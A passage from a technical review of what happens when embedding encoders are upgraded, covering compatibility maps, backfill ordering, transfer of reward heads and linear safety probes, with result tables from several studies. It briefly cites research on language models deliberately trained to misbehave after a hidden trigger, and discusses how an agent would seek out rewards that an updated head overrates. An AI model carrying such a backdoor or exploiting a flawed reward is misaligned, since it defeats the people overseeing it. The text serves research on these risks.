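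The next table gives the maps' recall as a percentage of the new model's for six of the fifteen pairs. The baseline to beat is the old model's recall, also as a percentage of the new model's. The researchers fitted each map on three different training sets, and the table shows the best result.

| Old to new encoder | Bar | Procrustes | Affine | Low-rank (64) | Low-rank (128) | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
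| MiniLM to bge-base | 94.7 | 47 | 64 | 25 | 50 | 63 |
| MiniLM to e5-base | 94.8 | 6 | 64 | 25 | 50 | 63 |
| bge-small to bge-base | 98.3 | 78 | 73 | 37 | 61 | 72 |
| bge-base to Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 97.1 | 86 | 86 | 36 | 70 | 85 |
| CodeSage, small to base (code) | 99.9 | 99 | 99 | 84 | 96 | 98 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6B to 8B | 95.4 | 96 | 96 | 60 | 86 | 96 |

The CodeSage maps would score very well by Drift-Adapter's standard, but using them is still worse than not upgrading, because the two models are almost equally good. Rank-64 maps did badly in every case, presumably because these encoders use far more than 64 directions to tell passages apart. On MiniLM to e5-base, Procrustes failed almost completely, while an affine map did as well as it did on bge-base. A shift or stretch between the two sets of embeddings would explain this, since the rotation that Procrustes fits can't correct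 either.

Maps beat the old model only in the upgrade between two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, a family of encoders built on language models. The best map beat it by 0.0044, which is 11% of the possible improvement and less than the 0.005 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest difference that counts.

It is hard for a map trained only to reproduce the old embedding to beat the old model by more than this, since a perfect reproduction would only match the old model. Most of the maps in the study fell far short of matching it on a gallery of a million passages, where small errors matter.

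The study also casts doubt on how widely Vejendla's figures apply. In the study's ten main passage pairs, 11% to 29% of the new model's top ten passages were missing from the old model's top fifty. A map that reproduced the old query perfectly could therefore recover at most 71% to 89% of the new model's top ten, depending on the pair.

The researchers also looked for a quick way to predict how well a map would work. Within the passage collection, the accuracy of the best rotation on held-out vectors had a correlation of 0.755 with the map's recall, but a similar measure did not predict recall when they pooled passages with code. They advise measuring the map directly against the old model.

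### Keeping what the new encoder knows

Byun's MKP-Adapter, published two months before the migration study, is a backward map h, built as a small two-layer network. A plain version of h minimises only the squared distance between h(x) and the old embedding of the same item. It has the same weakness as the distance penalty, which pulled Anna's badly lit photo towards Ben's. The influence loss uses labels to correct this, but MKP-Adapter is fitted to unlabelled vectors, so it also trains h to preserve the similarities between the new encoder's embeddings. If the new encoder places the dark photo close to Anna's other photos, h should keep it close to them.

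Three *preservation losses* do this:

- The *point-wise* loss trains a second map, g, to recover the original embedding from the mapped one, and penalises |g(h(x)) − x|². If two different new embeddings end up at the same point, g can't recover both.
- The *distance-wise* loss penalises any change in the cosine distance between two embeddings. It covers random pairs and each item's 100 nearest neighbours.
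- The *angle-wise* loss takes three embeddings, treats them as the corners of a triangle, and penalises any change in the angle at one corner.

A further weighting makes the items with the largest errors count more. λ sets the weight of all the preservation losses relative to the plain loss.

A rotation would make all three losses zero, so MKP-Adapter, like the λ-orthogonal map, lies between a strict rotation and an unrestricted map. Byun's tests show that the balance affects retrieval. In an upgrade between two multimodal encoders, E5-V and UniME, the old model found the right caption for a photo 78.08% of the time. The plain map scored 72.93%. The score was 82.03% with λ = 1 and 62.49% with λ = 500. With the preservation losses alone it was zero, which is the rotation problem again, because those losses don't fix the orientation of the space.

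The main comparison uses MMEB, a collection of 36 datasets covering classification, questions about images, retrieval and finding objects in pictures. In two of the upgrades, the old encoder is CLIP and the new ones, UniME and GME, are built on seven-billion-parameter language models that also process images. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the top result is correct.

| Query encoding | CLIP to UniME | CLIP to GME | E5-V to UniME |
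|---|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | 40.29 | 40.29 | 38.21 |
| Plain map | 20.03 | 41.43 | 43.51 |
| Plain map with Embedding Converter's distance term | 20.57 | 41.98 | 44.14 |
| Contrastive map | 39.27 | 46.37 | 49.95 |
| MKP-Adapter | 49.56 | 49.52 | 51.30 |
| New encoder, after a full backfill | 63.69 | 56.25 | 63.69 |

MKP-Adapter beats the old encoder in all three upgrades, with update gains of 40%, 58% and 51%. For CLIP to UniME, the plain map scores half as high as the old encoder, so the improvement depends on the preservation losses. Dropping only the angle-wise loss lowers the score from 49.56 to 41.55.

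For CLIP to UniME, MKP-Adapter raised the overall average but lowered the score on the ten classification datasets from 52.80 to 47.72, so an operator who mainly classifies pictures would be worse off. About 85% of the overall gain came from questions about images, where the score rose from 8.88 to 37.11. CLIP can't process an image and a question together, so Byun had to approximate the combination by adding their two vectors. The stored vectors were apparently good enough to find the right answer once a better encoder processed the question. A backward map probably helps most when the old encoder is weak at encoding queries rather than the gallery.

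Byun also ran both the queries and the gallery through the map, as an operator might for newly added items. For E5-V to UniME, this scored 86.30 at finding captions, compared with 86.52 for the unmodified new encoder. The plain map scored 76.88, worse than the old encoder. So new photos could be mapped and added to the old gallery with almost no loss in score, at least for these two encoders, whose vectors both have 4,096 numbers. CLIP's vectors have only 768, and a map from 4,096 numbers to 768 can't preserve every distance.

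XBT trains a map first and then fine-tunes the new encoder. When Byun tried it on the same upgrade, it did worse than the old encoder. Byun attributes XBT's earlier success on CLIP mainly to fine-tuning that improved the new model itself.

### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, plain least-squares maps often do worse than the old model. The studies differ on whether any map can clearly beat the old model, and the size of the upgrade explains much of that difference. The next table gives Byun's results as percentages of the new model's score, the scale used in the migration study.

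| Test | Bar | Plain map | MKP-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMEB, CLIP to UniME | 63 | 31 | 78 |
| MMEB, E5-V to UniME | 60 | 68 | 81 |
| Visual documents, CLIP to GME | 32 | 25 | 51 |
| Finding captions, E5-V to UniME | 90 | 84 | 95 |
| Finding images, E5-V to UniME | 94 | 93 | 98 |

On MMEB, MKP-Adapter reaches 78% to 81% of the new model's score in the two upgrades to UniME. This is enough to pass because the old encoders are much weaker than the new ones, and even the plain map passes in one of the two upgrades. The same percentages would fall well short of the 94.7% needed to pass in the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base.

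The last two rows are harder to explain this way, because their bars are close to those for the text encoders, yet MKP-Adapter still passes where the plain map fails. So the training loss also matters, and the migration study didn't test any map trained with preservation losses. Procrustes preserves distances exactly, so it can't adjust to the old gallery in ways that would change them.

However, E5-V and UniME are closely related. Both are fine-tuned from LLaVA-1.6, and their vectors have the same length. The one success in the migration study also came from a single model family, and in Jha and colleagues' tests, the encoders that matched without a map were probably derived from the same model. A map between related encoders has less to correct. For unrelated encoders, Byun's results cover only upgrades from CLIP, where the bar for success was lower.

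The migration study also used less training data, fitting its main Procrustes map on 10,000 pairs, while Byun used about 558,000 images with captions. When Byun reduced the training data for the upgrade from E5-V to UniME, MKP-Adapter trained on 10,000 pairs scored 77.71 on finding captions, just below the old encoder's 78.08. With 50,000 pairs, it scored 80.96. So a better loss might also have failed on the migration study's sample.

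The galleries also differ in size. Byun's standard photo test has 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, while the migration study's text gallery has a million passages. Byun reports that the method also performed strongly with 40,373 images and 201,865 captions, but that gallery is still far smaller than the migration study's. The medical records show how quickly a map with the same average error can fail in a crowded space.

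Neither study trains a map with preservation losses on a few hundred thousand text pairs and uses it to replace MiniLM with bge-base, an experiment that would separate these explanations. An individual operator can settle the question for their own system with less work by comparing a map with the old encoder. This takes some queries with known answers, the old gallery and a sample of pairs, and only the sample has to be re-embedded.

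## When do the stored items have to be encoded again?

A compatible encoder or a good map lets an operator put off backfilling, but the old vectors keep the old encoder's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained four encoders in sequence on 30%, 60%, 80% and 100% of a set of landmark photos. Search results were considerably worse when the gallery kept its first vectors than when it was backfilled after each update. They attribute the gap to how poorly the old vectors separate one landmark from another.

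*When the Bill Falls*, the November 2026 migration study, considers operators who want to shut down the old index. Until they do, they store two indexes and write every new document to both. They can't shut down the old one until every document has a new vector, so every method must eventually re-encode the whole collection. The methods differ only in when they re-encode and how good the search is in the meantime. This conclusion follows from the definition of a finished migration, not from an experiment. The study doesn't cover operators who deliberately stop halfway, which a backward-compatible encoder allows, but with lower accuracy and, after many updates, more version pairs that fail.

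### Searching a half-converted gallery

In a *cold refresh*, the operator keeps using the old encoder until the whole gallery has new vectors. Zhang and colleagues say this takes weeks or even months for billions of images. A hot refresh avoids the wait, but negative flips can make accuracy fall before it rises.

Suppose a fox query encoded by the new model has a cosine of 0.7 with the old vector of the right fox photo and 0.6 with the old vector of a cat photo, so the search returns the fox. If the operator re-encodes the cat photo first, and its new vector has a cosine of 0.75 with the query, the search returns the cat until the fox photo is also re-encoded and scores 0.95. If the operator had re-encoded the fox photo first, the search would have returned the fox throughout the backfill.

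Search can stay worse than it was with the old model until much of the collection has been re-encoded. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) describes a test on about 155,000 captions, in which a rotation mapped the new model's queries into the old model's embedding space. Search performed worse than with the old model until the researchers had re-encoded between 40% and 50% of the captions.

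### Which items to redo first

Zhang and colleagues re-encode the lowest-quality vectors first. They run each old vector through the new encoder's classifier, which takes little compute because the classifier is usually a single layer. A photo whose vector gets an ambiguous score, such as 40% cat and 35% fox, is re-encoded before one whose vector scores 95% cat. This order raised accuracy faster than a random one, but the classifier covers only the classes it was trained on, and most galleries contain others.

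Jaeckle, Faghri and colleagues (2023), in *FastFill*, estimate the order without relying on those classes. They first convert the old vectors with a forward map h, which gives an immediate improvement. The backfill then replaces the converted vectors with real new ones. The loss L for the map has two parts:

- the squared distance between the converted vector and the real new one
- the new encoder's classification loss, applied to the converted vector

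Two cat vectors can miss their target by the same distance, one towards the foxes and the other in a harmless direction. Distance alone doesn't distinguish them, but the classification loss penalises the miss towards the foxes.

The items with the largest L are the ones to redo first, but computing L requires the new vector, which is what the operator is trying to avoid. So a small extra layer learns to predict a number σ² from the old vector alone. It trains together with the map to minimise the average of

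L/σ² + (1/λ) log σ²,

where λ is a constant. A large σ² shrinks the first term and raises the second. For a fixed L, setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = λL, so the layer learns to output a number proportional to the loss it should expect. The operator sorts the gallery by σ² and starts at the top. On ImageNet, this order agreed with the true one on about five pairs of images in six.

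Jaeckle and colleagues score each method by its mean average precision (mAP) averaged over the whole backfill, from 0% to 100%. On ImageNet, a map trained on distance alone, with items re-encoded in random order, scored 40.47. Adding the classification loss raised this to 41.95, and adding the predicted order raised it to 44.84, so the order contributed about twice as much as the loss. Together they added 2.7 points on photos of places and 1.3 on faces, where the map was already good and there was less to improve.

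FastFill's order also gave better results on classes that neither encoder had trained on. The top result was right 17.9% of the time on average with FastFill's order and 15.2% with an order based on the classifier's uncertainty. With the old model, it was right 12.4% of the time.

The order of re-encoding can help a group that the old encoder handled badly. In a test on faces, researchers trained an old encoder on 500 men and only 50 women, and its accuracy was 90.6% for men and 68.7% for women. The map alone reduced this gap from 21.9 points to 9.4. Re-encoding 25% of the gallery reduced it to 1.2 points, the same as the new encoder's gap, because most of the photos re-encoded first were of women. With an earlier map and a random order, the researchers had to re-encode the whole gallery to reach that gap.

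FastFill has no rule for when to stop re-encoding. An operator who can re-encode 10% of the gallery can use it to choose which items, but not to determine whether 10% is enough.

*λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* re-encodes items in a simpler order, starting with those whose converted vectors lie furthest from their class average. In an upgrade to a vision transformer, the top result was correct 76.59% of the time on average over the backfill, compared with 75.06% for FastFill. The paper reports matching the new model's full accuracy after re-encoding less than half of the gallery.

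That saving may not carry over to other galleries. The average mAP over the backfill was 57.72, higher than the new model's 56.84, so some partly converted galleries must have outscored the fully backfilled one. This is probably because the researchers trained the map with labels for the same thousand classes they tested on, which gave the converted vectors information that the new model's vectors lacked. The backfill order also requires a class for every stored item, which a personal photo library doesn't have.

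### Merging two rankings

Seo and colleagues avoid comparing vectors from different encoders. During the backfill, they keep an old gallery that shrinks and a new gallery that grows. The software searches each gallery with a query vector from the same encoder, then merges the two lists by distance, closest first. This works for any two encoders without training. In their tests, accuracy rose steadily to the new encoder's full accuracy, which a hot refresh with a compatible encoder doesn't reach.

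Plain merging has two weaknesses. Every query has to go through both encoders, and distances in the two spaces may not be comparable. If the new encoder's distances are typically half as large as the old one's, a wrong new match at 0.25 ranks above a right old match at 0.30. Seo and colleagues therefore compute only the new query vector and use a backward map to get the old one from it. They train the map so that right matches in either gallery are closer than wrong matches in both, and they add a small trainable network on top of the new encoder.

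The next table shows the percentage of the accuracy gap between the old and new encoders that each method closed, averaged over the backfill. Waiting for a cold refresh to finish would score 0, and a steady rise from the old accuracy to the new would score 50.

| Method | ImageNet | Places | Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence loss, no backfill | 28 | 30 | 20 |
| Hot refresh with Zhang and colleagues' loss | 57 | 89 | 53 |
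| Plain merging | 49 | 55 | 49 |
| Merging with the trained map | 99 | 184 | 62 |

Plain merging is thus about as good as a steady rise. The 184% on Places probably has the same cause as the λ-orthogonal result, since those galleries contain only classes from the training set. The 13 points that the trained map added to plain merging on Market-1501 are a better guide to what an operator can expect, because that test set contains people who were not in the training photos.

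### Encoding what people search for

The migration study, which found that most maps do worse than the old model, recommends *window re-ranking* in most cases where an upgrade is worthwhile. It works like this:

1. The old encoder turns the query into a vector, and the old index returns the K′ nearest documents. These are the window.
2. The new encoder encodes the query and every document in the window that doesn't have a new vector yet.
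3. The software ranks the window by the new vectors, together with any good matches among the documents already re-encoded, and saves the new vectors.
4. A background process encodes the documents that no query has reached.

The operator can work out the cost in advance from the old index. Let N be the number of documents and P(d) the probability that the window of a random query contains document d. The document escapes one query with probability 1 − P(d) and escapes m independent queries with probability (1 − P(d))^m. The expected share of the collection encoded on demand after m queries is therefore

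1 − (1/N) Σ (1 − P(d))^m,

where the sum covers all the documents.

Suppose there are five photos and each query's window holds two of them. The photos' probabilities of appearing in the window must add up to 2, and in this example they are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. After three queries, the probabilities that each photo has not been re-encoded are 0.008, 0.064, 0.216, 0.512 and 1, which add up to 1.8. The expected share re-encoded is therefore 1 − 1.8/5 = 64%, or 3.2 photos. If every photo were equally likely to appear, the share would be 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. An even spread always gives the highest expected share, so an operator who knows only N, K′ and the number of queries can use it as an upper limit. The fifth photo never appears in a window, so only the background process will re-encode it.

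On a million web passages, with 6,980 different queries and a window of 50, 25% to 27% of the passages had to be encoded again, against an upper limit of 29%. A window of 25 roughly halved that share. The share changes with the size of the collection because the number of passages to encode again depends mainly on the number of queries. On the full collection of 8.8 million passages, the same queries required encoding only about a quarter more passages, and the share fell to 3.75%. On the code collection, which had nearly as many queries as functions, the windows covered every function, so no encoding could be postponed.

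In the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, searches with a window of 50 had a recall within 0.0023 of the new model's after 26.4% of the passages had been encoded. An ordinary rebuild at the same background speed had encoded 3% by then, and its users were still getting the old model's recall, which was 0.047 lower. The loss may be larger than measured, because the test has only about one known relevant passage per query, so missing other good passages outside the window doesn't lower the measured recall. For MiniLM to e5-base, the loss was 0.0037 on the main test and 0.0136 on a small set of queries with more thorough judgments.

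Delaying the re-encoding makes queries slower. With a window of 50, the average query had to wait for the new encoder to process 36 to 38 passages. The method also needs the old encoder for every query until the migration ends, so it was no help to customers who lost access to text-embedding-004.

### A billion items or a thousand goals

In the study, the new encoder took between 31 and 187 milliseconds to encode 50 passages on one RTX 4090 D, a high-end consumer graphics card. At that rate, encoding a search gallery of a billion passages again would take roughly 7 to 43 days, while encoding an agent's thousand stored goals of similar length would take roughly 0.6 to 4 seconds.

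| Items to encode | At 31 ms per batch | At 187 ms per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion passages | 7.2 days | 43 days |
| 1,000 stored goals | 0.6 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

The figures exclude the time to fetch the items and build an index, and larger batches would probably run faster. They are also for text, while a robot's goals may be photographs. But even if a photograph took a hundred times as long to encode as a passage, a thousand goals would take about six minutes. Refitting a reward head on 10,000 labelled text examples would take under 40 seconds of encoding, plus the time to fit it.

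An operator with a few hundred or a few thousand goals therefore has little reason to accept a less accurate compatible encoder or the errors of a map. The software can compute the new goal vectors while the old encoder is still running, then switch the encoder and the goals together, which avoids the half-converted stage that causes so much trouble in a large gallery. Re-encoding is less attractive for learning agents that keep large archives of past observations, because they have to re-encode them repeatedly as they learn.

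Stored items can be encoded again only if the operator has kept the source records. Zhang and colleagues note that privacy can prevent an operator from keeping the raw images, but storage space is no obstacle for a set of goals. A thousand photographs of 5 megabytes each take up only 5 gigabytes.

A new goal vector may no longer represent what the engineer meant, and the robot's threshold of 0.95 may also need to change. Choosing a new threshold requires saved pictures of several shut and open valves, not just the one photograph that defined the goal.

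## Do reward heads and probes trained on an old encoder work with a new one?

An engineer who still has the labelled examples can refit a reward head in minutes. But if the labels are gone, or dozens of teams have trained their own models on the same embeddings and nobody can make them all retrain at once, the old heads and probes have to work unchanged on the new embeddings. Their output, unlike search rankings, depends on more than the order of the similarities.

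### Why good rankings don't protect a reward

The valve robot's reward head computes r = w · z with w = (0, 1). Suppose a new encoder keeps the direction of every embedding but doubles the length of the embeddings of half-open valves.

| Valve | Old embedding | Old reward | New embedding | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Half open | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.2 |
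| Open | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so every search returns the same pictures in the same order as before. But the half-open valve now earns the highest reward, and a robot that maximises the reward will let gas escape.

Scaling every embedding to length 1 would fix this case but not every case. Suppose the new encoder places shut valves at (−0.5, 0.87) and half-open ones at (0.47, 0.88). A new picture of either kind is still closest to the stored picture of its own kind, but the half-open valve gets a slightly higher reward (0.88) than the shut one (0.87).

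When an update moves an embedding from z_old to z_new, the reward from a linear head with weights w changes by w · (z_new − z_old), so only movement along w matters. An embedding can move far at right angles to w without changing its reward. A reward head may therefore still work after an update that ruins search, or fail after one that barely changes search test scores.

Engineers who have a backward map, z_old ≈ Wz + t, can build it into the head:

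w · (Wz + t) = (Wᵀw) · z + w · t.

The result is a new linear head with weights Wᵀw and a constant w · t, so the map adds no computation when the robot runs. In the first valve example, where the space rotated by 90 degrees, the new weights are (−1, 0). The shut valve, now at (−1, 0), gets a reward of 1 again. Any error in the map along w still affects the reward.

### Models that other teams trained

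The most direct evidence comes from recommendation systems. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (Hu, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes a company where one team trains an encoder to recommend products and other teams train models on its embeddings for purposes the first team didn't foresee, such as detecting fraud. When the encoder changes, the other teams' models all stop working. Hu and colleagues say it can take years for every team to move to a new version.

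Their solution trains each new encoder together with a linear map that turns its embeddings into the previous version's. The training objective is

L(recommendation) + λ · (average squared distance between the mapped new embeddings and the previous ones).

The new embeddings can differ from the old ones, as long as a linear map can undo the change. For a model trained on version 0, the software multiplies a version 4 embedding by the four maps in turn, or by their precomputed product.

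Hu and colleagues tested this on public Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and groceries. They trained the first encoder on the earliest half of the data and a new one after each further tenth, for five versions in all. The architecture also grew between versions. They then used small networks, trained only on the first version's embeddings, for five other tasks, such as predicting whether a user would soon review anything again or whether an item's average rating would be high. The table shows how much accuracy each method lost compared with keeping every old encoder running. The ranges cover the three product categories, and each figure is an average over the versions.

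| Method | Loss on recommendations (%) | Loss on the other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first encoder | 26–28 | 0 |
| New encoders, no compatibility | 0 | 22–31 |
| Fine-tune the first encoder | 8–25 | 6–7 |
| Linear maps fitted after training | 0 | 6–10 |
| Distance penalty without a map | 9–11 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Linear map trained with the encoder | 3–4 | 1–2 |
| The same, with a multi-step loss | about 3 | 0.1–0.7 |

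The losses on the other tasks are larger than they look, because guessing already scores 50%. These tasks are scored by *AUC*, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. With the original embeddings, the networks scored 66% to 73%. Without any compatibility, they fell to between 50% and 51%, about the same as guessing. With maps fitted after training, the networks lost between a quarter and more than a third of their advantage over guessing. With the best method, they lost at most 2.4% of it.

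Operators who get their encoder from a provider can't use the best method. The distance penalty, which failed in Shen and colleagues' face experiment, keeps the other teams' models working here, but it makes recommendations much worse. Users' interests change, and the penalty discourages their embeddings from changing too.

### How errors grow along a chain of maps

Each map introduces a small error, and the maps applied after it can enlarge that error. Suppose the map from version 1 to version 0 doubles values along one axis. If the map from version 2 to version 1 is off by 0.1 along that axis, the error becomes 0.2 in version 0. Three maps that each stretch the axis by a factor of 1.5 would enlarge an error by a factor of about 3.4.

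Hu and colleagues' *multi-step loss* penalises the new map's error as it would appear in each earlier version's space, not just the previous one. It needs only the old maps, so the company can delete the old encoders. On the grocery data, it cut the performance loss on the other tasks from 2.17% to 0.07%. But when they used it to fit maps after the encoder was trained, the performance losses rose to 14–16%, so it helped only when the encoder could adapt too.

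Even without any stretching, if each update adds an independent error of the same size, the total error grows with the square root of the number of updates, so four updates produce twice the error of one. Hu and colleagues found slow growth of this kind, but over only four updates. They measured AUC, which depends only on ranking, so their results don't show whether a fraud detector with a fixed threshold would still flag the right share of items.

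*A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method in a live system at LinkedIn, where embeddings of members, jobs and recruiters feed several products. Migrating to a new version used to take months or quarters because the models that depend on the embeddings had to be retrained. LinkedIn now learns a linear map from each new version to the previous one and has to store only the map's weight matrix.

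Liu and colleagues report that the mapped embeddings reached parity in offline tests and online A/B tests. They state this in one sentence, without effect sizes or the number of versions covered. The paper's detailed A/B results, such as 1.5% more job applications, measure the benefit of the new embeddings, not the quality of the map. The parity tests could also have missed a small difference. Still, the parity result is evidence from real users that a model trained on one version's embeddings can keep working on the next.

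### Describing a point by its anchors

A map corrects new embeddings after the fact. An alternative is to train the head from the start on a description that doesn't depend on the orientation of the space. *Relative representations* do this by replacing an embedding with its cosine similarities to a fixed set of examples, called *anchors*:

z_rel = (cos(z, a₁), cos(z, a₂), …, cos(z, a_n)).

If each vector is described by its cosines with two anchors, the cat and the dog, the fox has the same description under both encoders. Its old vector is (0.8, 0.6) and its new vector is (−0.6, 0.8), but in both cases its cosine is 0.8 with the cat and 0.6 with the dog. A reward head trained on these descriptions would therefore give the fox the same reward under either encoder. Maiorca (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* that the rotations and uniform scalings that separate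 independently trained networks preserve angles. An update that changes the angles still changes the description. The engineers must also keep the anchors' source records, since the new encoder has to encode them again.

Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, applied the idea to agents that learn from pixels by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error with a reward. They split each agent into an encoder and a *controller*, the layers that turn an embedding into an action. Like a reward head, a controller is trained on one encoder's embeddings. They then combined encoders and controllers from separately trained agents and had the new agents play without further training.

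Training on relative representations is unstable because the encoder keeps changing, which changes the anchors' embeddings. R3L therefore updates these embeddings gradually, with a running average. The printed formula gives the newest embeddings 99.9% of the weight, which would smooth almost nothing, so the two weights are presumably swapped.

*Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, drops the special training. Its method, SAPS, fits an affine map between the embeddings of two already trained agents. To get matching pairs of frames, the researchers either replayed the same actions in both versions of the game or recoloured the frames. The table shows average scores in CarRacing, a simple top-down driving game.

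| Encoder | Controller | Trained together | No alignment | R3L | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green grass | Green grass, another training run | 829 | 175 | 781 | 822 |
| Red grass | Green grass | 854 | 157 | 810 | 859 |
| Distant camera | Green grass | 872 | 152 | 527 | 714 |
| Green grass | Slow driving | 996 | 148 | 268 | 764 |

The first row comes closest to an encoder update, since the two agents differ only in their training run. Joining them without alignment loses most of the score, and aligning them with either method recovers nearly all of it. In the slow-driving task, which heavily penalises speeding, R3L agents scored only 624 even when the researchers trained the whole agent together, so joining caused only part of the drop in that task.

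Both methods did much worse in games where small mistakes matter more. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, agents trained as a whole averaged 192 and 221 on two different backgrounds. SAPS combinations scored between 8 and 52, but below −200 when the controller came from a game with weaker gravity. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, R3L agents trained as a whole scored 20 or 21, but joined agents averaged between −7 and 8. Ricciardi and colleagues think that a small error in the embedding can cause a crash or a missed ball, while a car that drifts can steer back.

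Matched frames had a reported average cosine similarity of between 0.92 and 0.99 after alignment. The LunarLander scores show that a function trained on the embeddings can still fail even when similarity is that high.

### Probes on a language model's successor

A language model computes vectors called *activations* for each piece of text at every layer, and these can serve as embeddings. A *linear probe* is a small classifier trained on activations, for example to detect harmful requests. It scores an activation x as w · x + b, which is the formula for a linear reward head plus a constant. Developers often build a new language model by continuing to train an old one, so the new model starts with the old one's embedding space.

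*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a *distilled* model, which DeepSeek had made by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger reasoning model, R1. The training prompts for the probes came from XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process and killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of request it had not seen in training. The table shows the probes' AUC on the distilled models and how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated.

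| Base model | Old probe, base model | Old probe, distilled model | New probe, distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The old probes work about as well as before. On the chat models, the AUC changed by −0.006 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053 across all eight successors.

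If the rotation of 30 to 35 degrees were all that mattered, the probe would have kept 82% to 86% of the gap between safe and unsafe scores, measured in units of their spread, but it kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies at right angles to w, where it doesn't affect the probe's score. He found no clear relation between the size of the rotation and the change in AUC, so engineers should test an old probe directly rather than judge it by the angle.

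The probe's fixed threshold fared worse. Tsatsos found that, at their default thresholds, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that merely sound harmful on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The AUC hardly changed, so the scores of harmless and harmful prompts probably rose together. Adding a constant to every reward would likewise keep the ranking but make any fixed threshold unreliable, such as the valve robot's 0.95.

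A new probe trained on the successor with the same 450 prompts had a higher AUC than the old probe in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. Anyone who has kept the labelled prompts therefore has good reason to refit the probe.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for probes that detect true statements. On four sets of statements, a probe trained on the base version of Mistral-7B was at most 0.16 percentage points less accurate on the chat version's activations than the chat version's own probe. On a set about Spanish–English translation, it was 4.72 points more accurate.

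These results look better than those for Hu and colleagues' fine-tuned encoders, where the other teams' models lost 6% to 7%. But Hu and colleagues' encoders learned from new users and purchases at every step, while each of Tsatsos's successors is one step from its base.

### Which updates break probes and features

Some training changes a model's activations too little to test whether probes still work. Tsatsos compared base models with successors that had received only reinforcement learning, and their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. Changing the base model affects probes far more. Tsatsos cites MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), who studied models deliberately trained to misbehave after a trigger. They found that a direction that detected the trigger transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

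Results for *sparse autoencoders* are more mixed. These are dictionaries of directions, each of which should ideally represent one recognisable feature of the text. According to Tsatsos's summary, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary trained on base Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's prediction performance, compared with 99.01% for the chat model's own dictionary. But on an early two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that reconstructions were 7% to 8% worse and that the old features responded in different patterns.

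For models that don't share a starting point, engineers need a map between the two spaces. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. These models are different sizes, not successive versions, but their spaces also differ. In one test, the researchers mapped the activations of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model into the space of a 70-million-parameter one and applied the smaller model's probe. Averaged over eight classification tasks, this probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Using an old reward head through a backward map is the same operation.

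*Steering vectors* were less reliable. A steering vector is a direction that engineers add to a model's activations to change its output, for example to make it answer in French. Chen and colleagues mapped such vectors between two sizes of Gemma-2 and retuned their strength in the new model. On average the vectors still worked, but results for individual languages clustered near full transfer or near none. Vectors for languages that appear more often in text transferred better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

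The dictionaries' features split similarly. Those that track sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, mostly survived the map, while those that track meaning tended to survive well or hardly at all. "The valve is shut" is a matter of meaning, so a good average across many features is weak evidence that a feature tracking it survives.

### Reward heads themselves

None of these studies keeps a learned reward head while replacing its encoder, including in *reward models*, the networks that score a language model's answers during its training. A reward model normally includes its own encoder, so a developer can avoid compatibility problems by freezing the whole network, but must then keep running the old encoder. Compatibility matters only if the developer wants to move the head to a newer encoder.

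The probe results are the closest evidence for reward heads, since both use the same formula. They suggest that after one round of further training on the same base, an old head would still rank most situations correctly but might give them different values. If the head were applied through a map between the encoders, how well it worked would depend on the feature. Recalibration may not be enough. In the half-open valve example, no single scale and offset can turn rewards of 1, 1.2 and 0 back into 1, 0.6 and 0.

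Rare errors can do more harm in a reward head than in a probe, because an agent seeks out whatever the head scores highest. Suppose an update makes the head badly overrate one situation in a thousand. A search system with the same error rate would return a bad result once in a thousand queries, but an agent that compares a thousand randomly chosen situations has a 63% chance of finding at least one overrated one, and it will pick that one. Such errors barely change the average over a fixed test set. To find them, researchers would have to freeze a reward head, update the encoder, let an agent maximise the old head's reward, and then check with fresh human labels whether people wanted the situations it reaches.

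## What happens to an agent's stored goals when its encoder is updated?

When the encoder changes, an operator can replace a stored goal embedding in a fraction of a second by encoding the goal photograph again, without the labels or fitting that a reward head needs. But an agent that acts on a goal vector has usually learned other things in the same space, such as a model of what its actions do, and these also stop working.

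### Planning towards a goal vector

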